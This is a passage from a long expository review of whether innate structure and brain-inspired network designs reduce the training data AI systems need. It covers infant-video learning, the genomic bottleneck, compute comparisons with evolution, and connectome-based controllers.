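The network trained on child S grouped dogs together and vehicles together, without any labels during training. With a simple classifier added, it could also roughly locate objects that it had only learned to name. It was worse than the ImageNet network at separating objects from their surroundings, and it gave more weight to backgrounds. Another type of network, trained on the same video to complete pictures, usually got an object's colour and rough outline right but could not draw a dog's legs convincingly.

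More video might fix these weaknesses. The three children's recordings total only about 40 days of waking life, and Orhan and Lake estimate that a realistic childhood would need about a hundred times as much. They leave open whether a built-in bias towards objects might also be needed. But the results make it hard to argue that such a bias is necessary for learning broad categories.

### A network that can be questioned without labels

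Most of these results depended on a classifier that the researchers had trained with labels. Children learn most of what they know about the physical world without such labels. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) designed a system that doesn't need them either. They trained the Zero-shot World Model on 868 hours of BabyView, a collection of head-camera video from 34 young children. This is about three months of waking experience. "Zero-shot" means that the system attempts a task without any examples of it, and a world model is a network that predicts how a scene would change.

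The system's network learns from pairs of video frames taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It receives all of the first frame and a tenth of the second, and has to predict the rest of the second. Each frame is 256 by 256 pixels, cut into patches of 8 by 8, so the network receives about 100 of the second frame's 1,024 patches. The first frame shows what everything looks like, and the patches from the second are enough to show how the camera and the objects have moved. To predict well, the network has to work out the motion from those patches and apply it to the appearance of the whole scene.

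The designers can then query the network by changing its input slightly and comparing the predictions. For example, to find where a cup ends and the table begins, they shift one patch of the cup, as if someone had nudged it. The network predicts that the rest of the cup will move too and that the table will stay still, so the pixels it predicts will move mark out the cup.

Such answers can also be combined. Measuring how points shift between two frames gives motion. Applying the same measurement to views from two side-by-side cameras gives depth, since near things shift more than far ones. Applying a nudge and then measuring motion identifies objects, and with motion and objects the system can handle simple physical events.

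The results were strong for so little video:

- In real video, the system tracked motion about as well as networks trained on labelled examples of that task. On synthetic video it did slightly worse than they did.
- It judged which of two points was further away with more than 90 per cent accuracy.
- It marked out objects about as well as several versions of Mask2Former, a network trained with labels, but less well than SAM2, which learned from a very large set of human annotations.
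- It came close to 100 per cent on most tests of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or removes something.

A version trained on 132 hours from a single child, about two weeks of ten-hour days, performed similarly on most tasks. Learning from one child's data is much harder than learning from Orhan's mixture of recordings from hundreds of people.

The researchers had no human scores for these tests. They assumed people would score almost perfectly and used the best specialised networks as a stand-in for them, so the results can't show that the system sees as well as a child. The system also doesn't learn what anything is called, or even that two different cups are the same kind of thing, so its success doesn't confirm Orhan's projection, which was about naming objects in photographs.

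### Is the architecture responsible?

The Zero-shot World Model uses an ordinary vision transformer, with 170 million parameters in one version and a billion in another. Nothing in its architecture comes from neuroscience beyond what any transformer has. To find out what made the system work, Aw and colleagues kept the network and the video the same and changed the rest.

They first changed the prediction task, hiding 45 per cent of each frame instead of showing one in full and hiding 90 per cent of the other. The network still received the same total amount of information, but its performance dropped substantially, as it did when they hid 90 per cent of both frames.

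They then tested each of the two training objectives with two ways of reading out answers. Their own method nudges the input, and the standard one looks for patches with similar internal activity. The full system did best on every task, and changing either the objective or the readout made it worse. With the standard readout, the network was only about as good as other leading self-supervised networks, but nudging brought it up to the level of the specialised ones. Nudging did not work well on a network trained with equal masking, because that network had not learned to represent motion in a few patches, so moving one patch did not have a clean effect.

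The efficiency therefore comes from the training objective together with the readout. A comparison with V-JEPA2, which learns from video by predicting the internal features of hidden regions instead of their pixels, also supports this. When the researchers trained V-JEPA2 on BabyView instead of its usual data, its alignment with higher visual areas fell by 10.4 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for the Zero-shot World Model. But they did not train a convolutional or recurrent network in the same way, so a brain-derived layout might still further reduce the amount of video needed.

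The readouts also contain knowledge that the network did not learn. Someone had to write a procedure that treats things that move together as parts of the same object. Aw and colleagues accept this, and propose that evolution may have wired similar procedures into the brain. They call their position a form of "architectural nativism", in which the learner inherits a small scaffold and acquires its content from experience. Their scaffold includes the learning algorithm and the readouts, so "architectural" covers much more than the layout of connections. On this view, a designer borrowing from the brain would study what it predicts and how it uses those predictions, as well as how its neurons connect.

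### Could the difference lie in the data?

Networks trained on almost the same recordings did much worse when the task involved words. *EgoBabyVLM* trained two standard designs on 863 hours of BabyView video and its accompanying speech. One learned to match pictures with the right text, and the other learned to produce text from pictures. On tests of whether a word or sentence fits a picture, the matching network scored 53.6 per cent and the text-producing network scored 50.5, where guessing gives 50. After training on a similar amount of captioned photographs, the same designs scored 66.5 and 61.9.

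Changing the data made more difference than changing the design. The organisers' explanation is that people rarely describe what is in front of a child's camera at that moment. On their 0-to-1 measure of how well words and images correspond, the captioned photographs scored 0.916 and the infant video 0.012. To test the explanation, they shuffled captions among the photographs. The matching network's score fell from 66.5 to 65.9 with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6 with half, 61.2 with three-quarters and 48.8 with all.

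This is good evidence that correspondence matters, but it may not be the whole explanation. Even with three-quarters of its captions mismatched, the network did clearly better than the one trained on infant video. The images in the infant video also seem to be less useful than the photographs. On object recognition tests that involve no language, the visual part of the network scored about 51 after training on BabyView and about 66 after training on the photographs. Children still learn words in these conditions, perhaps with the help of pointing, gaze and memory of what just happened, which neither design was built to use.

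Newborns see a blurrier world with weaker colours than a baby's camera records, and their vision sharpens over the first year. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, imitated this progression. For the first 30 per cent of training, their networks received images that began heavily blurred and almost grey, then became sharper and more colourful in five stages. Ordinary training followed. Throughout, the objective also trained the networks to represent neighbouring frames similarly, as in the chick experiments.

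The researchers applied the method to convolutional networks and vision transformers, with two different learning algorithms. They report better object recognition and depth perception than with standard self-supervised training, both on videos of single objects and on about 35,000 frames from child S. These results offer a rival explanation for some of the brain's efficiency. Infants may learn well partly because their eyes and visual system mature slowly, so they see a simplified world first. A designer can give any network that advantage by processing the images, without changing the network's connections.

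It is unclear how much training the advantage would save, because Cai and colleagues compared performance rather than the number of images needed to reach the same score. They also chose the 30 per cent by searching for the value that worked best, and their full method changes both the order of the images and the objective.

The order of events in a child's life seems to matter less. Aw and colleagues trained one version of their single-child model on clips in the order the child experienced them, showing it each clip only once. It did about as well as the version trained on shuffled clips. But the clips were equally sharp at every age, so the comparison could not show whether early blur helps.

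## Did evolution pay part of the human training budget?

The networks in the chick and child experiments started with random weights, but natural selection had shaped the chicks' and children's nervous systems over hundreds of millions of years. A training budget that starts at birth may therefore leave out much of their training. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues that animals seem to learn so fast because most of their behaviour comes from evolved wiring specified by the genome, rather than from a clever learning algorithm.

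Part of the evidence is that young animals have little time to learn. Many cope well within about 12 days of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. But an early ability isn't always innate, since general-purpose networks learned the chicks' task from images of the chamber. Fostering experiments with deer mice are more convincing. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and pups raised by another species still dig like their biological parents.

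Inherited wiring also gives animals a base for learning. Rat pups form a map of space in the hippocampus the first time they explore outside the nest, but the content of the map depends on where they are. Monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces at first sight, but they still have to learn to recognise individuals. Zador suggests that the brain's language areas may give children a similar scaffold for learning grammar and vocabulary. This claim matters most for human-like learning, but it is also the most disputed part of the argument. The clearest examples of innate behaviour come from insects and other short-lived animals, while humans perhaps spend longer learning than any other species.

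Zador describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its life. In the outer loop, evolution keeps the wiring rules of the animals that leave the most offspring. A network that starts from random weights has to get from one training run what an animal gets from both loops, so Zador says "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for this training as "supervised learning".

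### How much can a genome pass on?

A list of the connections in a single visual area would already exceed the genome's capacity. V1 has about 140 million neurons in each hemisphere, with about 1,000 synapses per neuron. It takes about 35 bits to specify which neuron is at the other end of a synapse, so a full list for one hemisphere would need

(1.4 × 10⁸) × 1,000 × 35 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹² bits.

The human genome holds about 8 × 10⁹ bits, or one gigabyte. The list for this one area is therefore about 600 times too long to fit, even if the genome encoded nothing else. For the whole brain, Zador assumes 10¹⁴ synapses at 37 bits each, a total of about 460,000 times what the genome can hold.

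A small animal's genome has room to specify all the connections between its neurons. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect takes about 90,000 bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) puts the capacity of the worm's genome at about 200 million bits.

A large brain has to inherit wiring rules instead. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" is a single rule that can wire a grid of any size. Other rules connect cells whose surfaces carry matching molecular markers, or repeat one small circuit many times. Convolution is also such a rule. At 32 bits each, the 52.8 million weights of CORnet-S take up 1.7 billion bits, about a fifth of the genome's capacity. The genome is therefore too small to list a large brain's synapses, but animals could still inherit a detailed set of visual filters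 if development can copy them across the visual field.

Genome size limits how much structure animals can inherit, but it doesn't show how much useful structure they do inherit. Zador suggests that the limit may even help, because a small genome has to favour general rules over details that matter only once. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours, so mammals could have evolved larger genomes. This is only weak support for Zador's suggestion, since a larger genome doesn't necessarily contain more wiring rules.

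### Growing a network from a small genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether compact rules can produce a network that works without further training. They used small "genome" networks, one for each layer, to generate the weights of a large network that performs the task. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label, which stands for the molecular markers on a real cell. A genome network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every connected pair produces all the weights for its layer.

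The researchers trained the two networks in turn:

1. They gave the large network random weights and trained it briefly on the task.
2. They trained the genome network to predict the resulting weights from the neurons' labels. It was too small to reproduce them exactly, so it had to find regularities.
3. They replaced the large network's weights with the genome network's predictions.
4. They trained the large network briefly again from this new starting point, and repeated the cycle 500 times in the image experiments.

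They then tested the large network with the generated weights and no further training. Guessing would score 10 per cent on both image tasks.

| Task | Weights and biases in the large network | Compression | Score before training | Score after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
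| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

On the photographs, a genome of about 15,000 numbers gave the network most of its eventual accuracy. CORnet-S, whose initial weights were sampled randomly, had only 5 per cent. The genome network specifies each connection separately, so it can preserve more of the fit between layers than random sampling does.

The method also worked on tasks that involve learning from rewards. For the video game *BeamRider*, the researchers compressed a network of 3.3 million weights 492-fold and kept nearly all of its performance. The score before training remained excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression, and results for *Space Invaders* were similar. Another task was to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as possible. With 4.9-fold compression, the cheetah ran well from the first attempt, although its network had only 6,092 weights to begin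 with.

Some of this compression is unsurprising, because trained networks contain a lot of redundancy. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that standard pruning can remove 90 per cent of a network's weights with little loss of accuracy. The compression achieved in the game experiments exceeds the 600-fold that V1 would need but is far below the 460,000-fold needed for a whole brain. Larger networks might compress further, because the number of digits needed to label each neuron uniquely grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The experiments did not test networks anywhere near the size of a whole brain.

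### Is a head start the same as faster learning?

The genome gave the networks a higher starting score, but they did not learn any faster afterwards. Shuvaev and colleagues plotted accuracy on CIFAR-10 against training time for several levels of compression. When they shifted each curve along the time axis, it matched the curve of a network that had started from random weights.

If f(C) is the accuracy of an ordinary network after C passes through the data, the network with generated weights has an accuracy of

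f(C + H),

where H is the head start. This saves a fixed amount of training, whereas a lower A or a higher exponent in the scaling law saves a fixed or growing multiple. Suppose H is five passes. A level that normally takes six passes then takes one, but a level that normally takes 100 still takes 95. An inherited head start could therefore account for a foal's first steps but save only a small part of a long education.

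For the task that shaped the genome, this falls short of the large saving in data that Zador suggests in his essay in The Transmitter. Other results from Shuvaev and colleagues are more encouraging. In one control on the handwritten digits, they shuffled the generated weights, and the network started out no better than guessing but learned markedly faster. The distribution of the weights alone can therefore speed up learning without improving initial accuracy.

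Inherited weights could also speed up learning on a new task. The researchers used a genome trained on CIFAR-10 to initialise a network that then learned to read house numbers from street photographs. Training from random weights took about 20 passes through the data. Starting from a network already trained on CIFAR-10 cut this to about one pass, and the genome did equally well with 92 times fewer parameters. Training on aeroplanes and cats doesn't determine which output should stand for which digit, so the benefit has to come mainly from faster learning.

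The benefit depended on which layers the new network inherited. When it inherited only the first layer, it reached 50 per cent accuracy in 3.2 passes with the genome's weights, compared with 4.8 with the original uncompressed weights. This supports Zador's idea that compression favours general features. But when it inherited only the last two layers, it learned more slowly than from random weights. A genome trained on handwritten digits also slowed learning on pictures of clothes.

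The simulated cheetah showed how compression can help an animal adapt. Without compression, the cheetah often learned to tumble or slide on its back, which earned as much reward as running. The compressed networks learned only to run conventionally. When the researchers increased gravity by 50 per cent, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered within several hundred attempts, while the uncompressed ones took much longer.

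Evolution has good reason to favour a head start even if it doesn't speed up later learning. Shuvaev and colleagues modelled an animal's chance of still being alive as

p(t + 1) = p(t) × [1 − α(1 − c(t))],

where p(t) is the probability that the animal is alive at time t, c(t) is the share of its decisions that are correct, and α is the danger of a mistake. If α is 0.1, an animal that starts at 94 per cent correct has a 0.6 per cent chance of dying in the first step. One that starts at 10 per cent has a 9 per cent chance. In their simulation, animals with high innate ability took over the population within several dozen generations. The model leaves out parental care, which lets young mammals survive while they are still helpless. An engineer also has less need for competence at birth, because a network can make its early mistakes before anyone uses it.

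Producing the head start also takes training. For the handwritten digits, the 500 cycles used 5 million image showings, or about 83 passes through the data. Ordinary training takes about 20 passes, so at least five new networks have to inherit the genome before it saves any training. The CIFAR-10 genome took 5,000 passes. Evolution can spread this training over all the animals that inherit the result, but a researcher who trains only one network has to count all of it toward that network.

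### How much compute did a lifetime and evolution take?

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation in one human lifetime and in all of evolution, measured in FLOPs. These were two of the six "anchors" in a forecast of when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution.

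For the lifetime figure, Cotra assumed that a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach its peak:

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOPs.

The evolution figure starts with the first animals that had neurons. Cotra assumed a typical population of 10²¹ tiny ancestors, each with a nervous system like a roundworm's that performs 10⁴ operations a second. Together they perform 10²⁵ operations a second, and they had about 10¹⁶ seconds:

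10²⁵ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOPs.

By Cotra's estimates, evolution used 100 million billion times as much computation as one human lifetime. These estimates are rough, especially because nobody knows exactly how to convert neural activity into FLOPs.

Current training runs are much closer to the lifetime figure. Our World in Data reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any notable model, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took under 10²⁶ FLOPs and often far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

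| What the computation produced | FLOPs | Human lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| One person, from birth to age 32 | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 100 |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 9.4 × 10²⁶ | About 940 |
| All animals with neurons, up to modern humans | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁷ |

The estimate for GPT-6 Astra comes from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, Epoch AI gives its estimates margins of error from a factor of three to a factor of 31 in either direction. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate, so the list may be missing a larger training run.

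Cotra expected an artificial network to need more than 10²⁴ FLOPs. The lifetime anchor allowed about 1,000 times as much, or 10²⁷ FLOPs, partly because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸ because companies could already afford the lower amounts and had not produced such a model. Cotra still gave this anchor a probability of only 5 per cent, and the evolution anchor 10 per cent.

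GPT-6 Astra's training compute is close to 10²⁷ FLOPs, but that doesn't confirm the lifetime anchor. Cotra's estimates assumed the training methods of 2020, and training now produces more learning per FLOP. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that the forecast's largest error was underestimating this improvement. Cotra had expected methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200 per cent a year. Over five years, those rates would cut the compute needed about fourfold and more than 200-fold, respectively.

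The evolution figure reflects the wastefulness of the search more than the value of its result. GPT-6 Astra used about a hundred-trillionth as much computation as evolution did. In 2020, Cotra noted that networks had already made substantial progress in object recognition and motor control, which evolution had also selected for, with far less computation. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, took about 10²³ FLOPs to train, an amount evolution would have used in less than a second. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a noisy measure of ability because it depends so much on luck.

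### Can neuroscience read off what evolution found?

A supporter of brain-derived priors can reply that nobody needs to repeat evolution's search, because its result fits in a gigabyte and copying it would take much less computation than finding it did. Zador hoped that maps of neural wiring would make such copying possible, and pointed to a project to trace every synapse in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. If researchers can recover the important rules from such maps, they can benefit from evolution's 10⁴¹ FLOPs without repeating them.

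But a map of an adult brain combines what the animal inherited with what it learned. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare individuals with different experiences, or map brains before the animals have learned much. The genome contains only the inherited part, and scientists can already read its sequence. They can't yet read a brain design from it, because the genome acts through a long development in which cells divide, move and respond to one another. In the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, decoding the artificial genome only required running a small network on pairs of labels.

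Cotra doubted that researchers could soon build something similar, because they would have to work out how the genome directs brain growth or invent an equally effective scheme. Such a design would perform millions of operations per parameter at each step, compared with between one and 100 in ordinary networks. It is also unclear whether gradient descent could find good settings for so few parameters when each one affects so much. *Complex computation from developmental priors* (2023) likewise reports that researchers have not yet reproduced evolution's search in a way that systematically discovers powerful architectures.

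Researchers can still benefit from evolution's work without the whole decoding scheme. The idea of local wiring came from recordings of individual cells in the visual cortex, decades before anyone could sequence a genome. Researchers can therefore avoid repeating some of evolution's search by copying one principle at a time, but they need to test whether each one reduces training.

### Does pretraining take evolution's place?

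Developers usually train a large network once on a huge, general collection of data, a stage called pretraining, and then adapt it to many tasks. Zador's comparison suggests that pretraining partly substitutes for evolution. If so, comparing all of pretraining with a child's experience is unfair. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, trained on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra equates to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. If most of that training substitutes for evolution, the fairer comparison is between a child learning something new and a pretrained network learning the same thing.

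This weakens the case for brain-derived priors. A general network could acquire its inductive biases from data, as vision transformers did when they learned to attend to neighbouring patches. The developer does this training once and every later task benefits, just as the genome trained on CIFAR-10 helped a network to classify house numbers. Pretraining at the compute levels in the table also takes far less computation than evolution did.

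However, pretraining passes on much more than a genome could. Zador points out that developers usually transfer all or most of a network's weights, while an animal inherits only what fits in its genome. The 1.5-billion-parameter language model in Kaplan and colleagues' scaling study is tiny by current standards, but at 16 bits per weight it would take up about three gigabytes, three times the capacity of the human genome. The success of pretraining shows that a rich inheritance can speed up later learning, but it doesn't show that children inherit as much.

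Pretraining also includes things that every child has to learn. No genome contains English vocabulary, but a language model acquires it during pretraining, along with any more general biases. Some of those 300 billion tokens therefore correspond to a child's learning and some to evolution's contribution, and the total doesn't reveal the split. One way to find out would be to pretrain a network on several languages, then count how many words of a language left out of pretraining it needs to become fluent. That count could be compared with the number of words a child needs, counted from birth.

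## Do designs copied from nervous systems learn faster, and is the copied part responsible?

Researchers who copy evolution's results one principle at a time have to check that each principle helps. Several groups have built networks from the circuits of worms, flies and mice, and some report that these learn faster, or with fewer weights, than general-purpose networks. But such a network usually differs from its rival in several ways at once. It may be smaller, start from better weights or have had more attention from its designers. Three controls help to find out which difference matters:

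1. Train a rival of the same size, tuned with the same care, that lacks the borrowed design. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) sets up this comparison for a puzzle-solving network with 27 million parameters. Its four rivals have 25 to 28 million, and only the module that does the reasoning differs.
2. Shuffle the wiring, so that each neuron keeps its number of connections but they lead to different neurons. If the shuffled network learns equally well, the exact wiring diagram wasn't responsible.
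3. Remove the borrowed features one at a time and train the network again.

### A worm's swimming circuit

The roundworm *C. elegans* swims by sending waves of bending down its body. Neurons that oscillate on their own start the wave, and a small circuit repeated along the body carries it towards the tail. In each segment, neurons sense that the segment in front has bent, then contract the muscle on the same side and inhibit the muscle on the opposite side.

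Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, turned this circuit into a controller for a simulated swimmer with five joints. The controller uses the same weights for every segment and both sides of the body, so it has only four parameters to learn. They compared it mainly with a fully connected network that had two hidden layers of 256 units and 73,226 parameters. They trained both for 5 million time steps with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. They also ran evolution strategies, which test random changes to the weights and favour those that earn more reward, for 50 million steps.

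The worm controller swam well before any training. It then improved with much less data than the large network and ended up performing almost as well. Smaller versions of the large network, down to 74 parameters, did worse than the full-size one, so having few parameters doesn't explain the worm controller's success.

The researchers also removed its features in turn:

- Giving each connection its own weight raised the number of parameters from four to 30 and made learning slightly less efficient.
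- Starting from random weight sizes removed most of the head start, but the controller still learned.
- Letting each connection be either excitatory or inhibitory, with the choice made at random at the start, prevented it from learning in the time allowed.
- Adding all the missing connections as well, which turned the circuit into a small fully connected network, restored learning. The final performance was similar to the worm controller's.

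Given the last result, the worm's excitatory and inhibitory signs are crucial mainly because its wiring is so sparse. In a sparse circuit, a signal has few routes from sensor to muscle, and one wrong sign can spoil a route. A dense network has many routes, and some are likely to have suitable signs by chance. Bhattasali and colleagues offer a similar explanation. In a related finding, Etter reports that if inhibition balances excitation, networks whose units are each purely excitatory or purely inhibitory, like most neurons, can train as efficiently as ordinary networks, but reports no advantage over them.

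The clearest benefits of the worm design are its head start and its tiny size. Some of the head start comes from the oscillator, whose period the researchers set by hand at 60 time steps, so the network didn't have to learn a rhythm. Because the circuit repeats, the researchers could also add or remove segments to make the trained controller swim in bodies with more or fewer joints, without further training. An ordinary fully connected network can't do this because it has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

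### From swimming to walking

Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion*, tried the same approach on a four-legged robot, which can fall over, unlike a swimmer that moves in a flat plane. A mammal's nervous system is also much larger than a worm's, and nobody had mapped every connection in a mammal's spinal cord, so they modelled whole populations of neurons known from work on cats and mice. Each leg has one population that bends it and another that straightens it, and the two inhibit each other, so they take turns. Connections between the legs' circuits make the legs move together or alternate, which produces different gaits. In real animals, such circuits can work with little input from the brain. Animals with most of the brain cut off from the spinal cord can still walk on a treadmill, and even change gait.

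The spinal walking controller uses 92 parameters, which the researchers expanded to 708 during training to make learning easier. The fully connected controller they compared it with had 79,372. On the hardest task, running over bumpy ground, the spinal controller reached its final performance about 8 million time steps before the fully connected one did. On flat ground, its final performance was slightly lower. When the researchers moved both controllers from the simulator to a real robot, the robot fell immediately with the fully connected controller but walked on most trials with the spinal one.

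Shrinking the rival again made it worse, so the difference wasn't due to size alone. But the researchers had tuned the rhythm circuit by hand until it produced the right gaits, then frozen it, while the rival had to learn a gait from scratch. They chose a rival with no built-in knowledge to measure how much such knowledge helps. Engineers have long built rhythm generators for robots without copying particular types of neuron, and one of those would be a better rival for testing whether the biological details matter. The results support the claim that a built-in rhythm reduces the training needed, but they don't show that a mammal's spinal wiring produces a better rhythm than an engineer's design could.

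The design also needed a lot of reworking to suit another body. In November 2026, Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues applied it to a realistic simulated rat with 31 controlled joints or groups of joints, in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*. The original walking circuit did far worse than a new version with richer sensory feedback and more stages between the rhythm and the muscles. The new version earned at least as much reward as fully connected networks and moved more naturally. It learned to stand, walk, trot and bound without copying recordings of real rats, which earlier work on this body had needed for natural movement.

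Some of this success came from the simulated muscles. The researchers trained the same circuit with four ways of turning its output into movement. It earned the most reward when it controlled pairs of opposing, spring-like muscles, and the least when it set the turning force at each joint directly. A comparison that gave only the brain-derived controller such muscles would wrongly attribute some of their benefit to the neurons.

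Two further tests altered the rhythm circuit after training. Randomly changing its connection strengths, typically by about half, left trotting as the main gait, so the gait hardly depends on the exact strengths. Silencing two types of neuron that make the legs alternate turned the trot into a bound, as it does in mice, while silencing two other types left the trot intact. The silencing test shows which neurons produce a gait in the finished controller. To find out which neurons speed up learning, the researchers would have to remove them before training.

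### What does the fly's wiring contribute?

Researchers have mapped the connections in the fruit fly's whole brain, so a network can copy them. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses this map, called a connectome, as the layout of a controller for a simulated fly. The controller learned to imitate movements faster than the baseline models and with smaller errors. The paper concludes that the connectome's organisation is suited to controlling a physical body.

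A shuffling experiment on a smaller circuit gave a less favourable result. The fly's internal compass is a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. In a pilot for *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), researchers trained 18 networks to remember a heading. Six had the real wiring, six had a quarter of it shuffled, and six had as much shuffled as possible, which moved 70 per cent of the connections. The shuffling kept each neuron's number of connections the same.

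The most heavily shuffled networks held a heading for 40 steps as well as those with the real wiring, and better than the partly shuffled ones. The researchers excluded two of the six networks with real wiring because they failed to learn the task, a rule set in advance. In the other four, the possible states of activity formed a ring, which is a natural way to represent a direction. None of the 12 shuffled networks passed the test for a ring. The real wiring thus made the networks more like the fly's compass but no better at this task. The pilot was small, and a longer or noisier task might reveal an advantage for the ring.

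*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (Li, Yamauchi and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether the fly's visual system could inspire a network for ordinary photographs. The network, FlyVision, borrows general features of the fly's circuit rather than individual connections. As in the fly, one input channel responds to spots brighter than their surroundings and another to darker spots. Three recurrent stages follow, in which four groups of units exchange signals. Each stage also contains ordinary convolutions.

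The researchers trained a large FlyVision and ResNet-18, a small ResNet, from scratch on ImageNet. Both made 90 passes through the images.

| Network | Parameters | Operations per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlyVision Large | 3.7 million | 14.8 billion | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 million | 3.6 billion | 69.3% |

A later variant of FlyVision reached 66.5 per cent. The fly-inspired network stores about a third as many weights as ResNet-18, but it is slightly less accurate. It was trained on the same number of images and needed about four times as much arithmetic per image, so it reduced neither the training data nor the computation. On CIFAR-10, where both networks trained for 100 passes, it scored 78.0 per cent and ResNet-18 scored 83.4 per cent.

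FlyVision did better on chest X-rays. After pretraining on ImageNet, a smaller version classified 92.6 per cent correctly, one percentage point more than a pretrained ResNet-18. It also used about a third as much arithmetic per image, because in this experiment each stage ran only once. Needing less computation is useful for a hospital with limited hardware, but both networks were already pretrained, so the result doesn't show how quickly either learned to recognise images.

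The study can't show which fly feature helped, or whether any did. ResNet-18 has three times as many parameters as FlyVision Large, so a convolutional network of FlyVision's size would be a fairer test of whether the fly's circuit uses its weights well. For future work, Li and colleagues propose varying the wiring, the recurrence, the bright and dark channels and the signs of the connections independently, at equal size and with equal training.

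### Mouse cortex in a recurrent network

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, did separate the features they borrowed from the brain. They used MICrONS, a public dataset that combines a map of a piece of mouse visual cortex with recordings of the same neurons' activity. Their main networks had 312 recurrent units, each standing for one recorded neuron. They built 11 versions that differed in three ways.

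Some versions started from functional weights, which the researchers calculated from the recordings. For each pair of neurons, they computed

starting weight = random positive number × correlation × spike-timing similarity,

so neurons that had been active together in the mouse began with stronger connections. They then scaled the whole set of weights to keep the network's activity stable. The other versions started from a standard set of random weights.

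The second ingredient was position, used in a training penalty that discouraged strong connections between distant units. The distances came either from the real neurons or from an artificial grid. The third ingredient was a measure of how easily signals can pass between two neurons by all possible routes. Some versions included this measure in the penalty, and others used it as a target that the trained network had to match.

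The researchers trained each version 20 times on three simple decision tasks, with 5,120 training trials repeated ten times. In one-choice inference, the network receives a goal, waits, and picks whichever of two moves leads towards it. In the perceptual task, it picks the stronger of two noisy signals. In go/no-go, it remembers whether to respond. The table shows average accuracy for six of the conditions. All except the plain network use the route measure as a target.

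| Starting weights | Positions | One-choice | Perceptual | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | Real | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |
| Functional | Grid | 96.3% | 86.2% | 92.7% |
| Functional, rearranged | Real | 96.3% | 84.7% | 95.1% |
| Functional, redrawn | Real | 72.2% | 53.2% | about 50% |
| Standard random | Real | 75.8% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Standard random (plain network) | None | 62.5% | about 50% | about 50% |

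The functional weights made the largest difference. Real positions helped some networks that lacked functional weights. When the penalty included the route measure, networks with standard random weights and real positions reached 81 per cent on the perceptual task and 94 per cent on go/no-go, while the same design on a grid stayed near 50 per cent. In networks with the functional weights, replacing the real positions with a grid made no statistically significant difference on any task.

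Rearranging the functional weights so that they no longer matched the neurons they came from did no detectable harm. Performance therefore did not depend on which neurons had worked together. However, redrawing the weights at random from the same overall distribution ruined performance on two of the tasks. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that the original weights contain useful structure beyond their distribution. The two results are hard to reconcile, because rearranging also keeps the distribution and is supposed to destroy the structure. The rearrangement may have preserved some pattern among the weights, or the redrawing may have changed how strongly activity builds up in the network. A control using random positive weights, scaled in the same way but with no mouse data, could help decide between these explanations, but none of the 11 versions provides it.

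The plain network is also a weak baseline. The go/no-go task has only two different trials, yet the plain network performed no better than chance after more than 50,000 presentations. Such a complete failure on an easy task suggests that its training settings suited it badly. The penalty on strong connections may be one reason. The researchers used the same penalty setting throughout, but in most versions they multiplied each weight by a distance, by the route measure or by both before adding up the penalty, so the same setting can restrict some versions much more than others.

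Shakiba and colleagues report that moderate changes to the settings did not remove the main differences, and that training for 50 passes instead of ten brought no real improvement. They also found similar patterns with neurons from two other recordings. The effect of the functional weights is therefore repeatable within this setup. Tuning the plain network separately would show how much of the effect remains against a stronger baseline.

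### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

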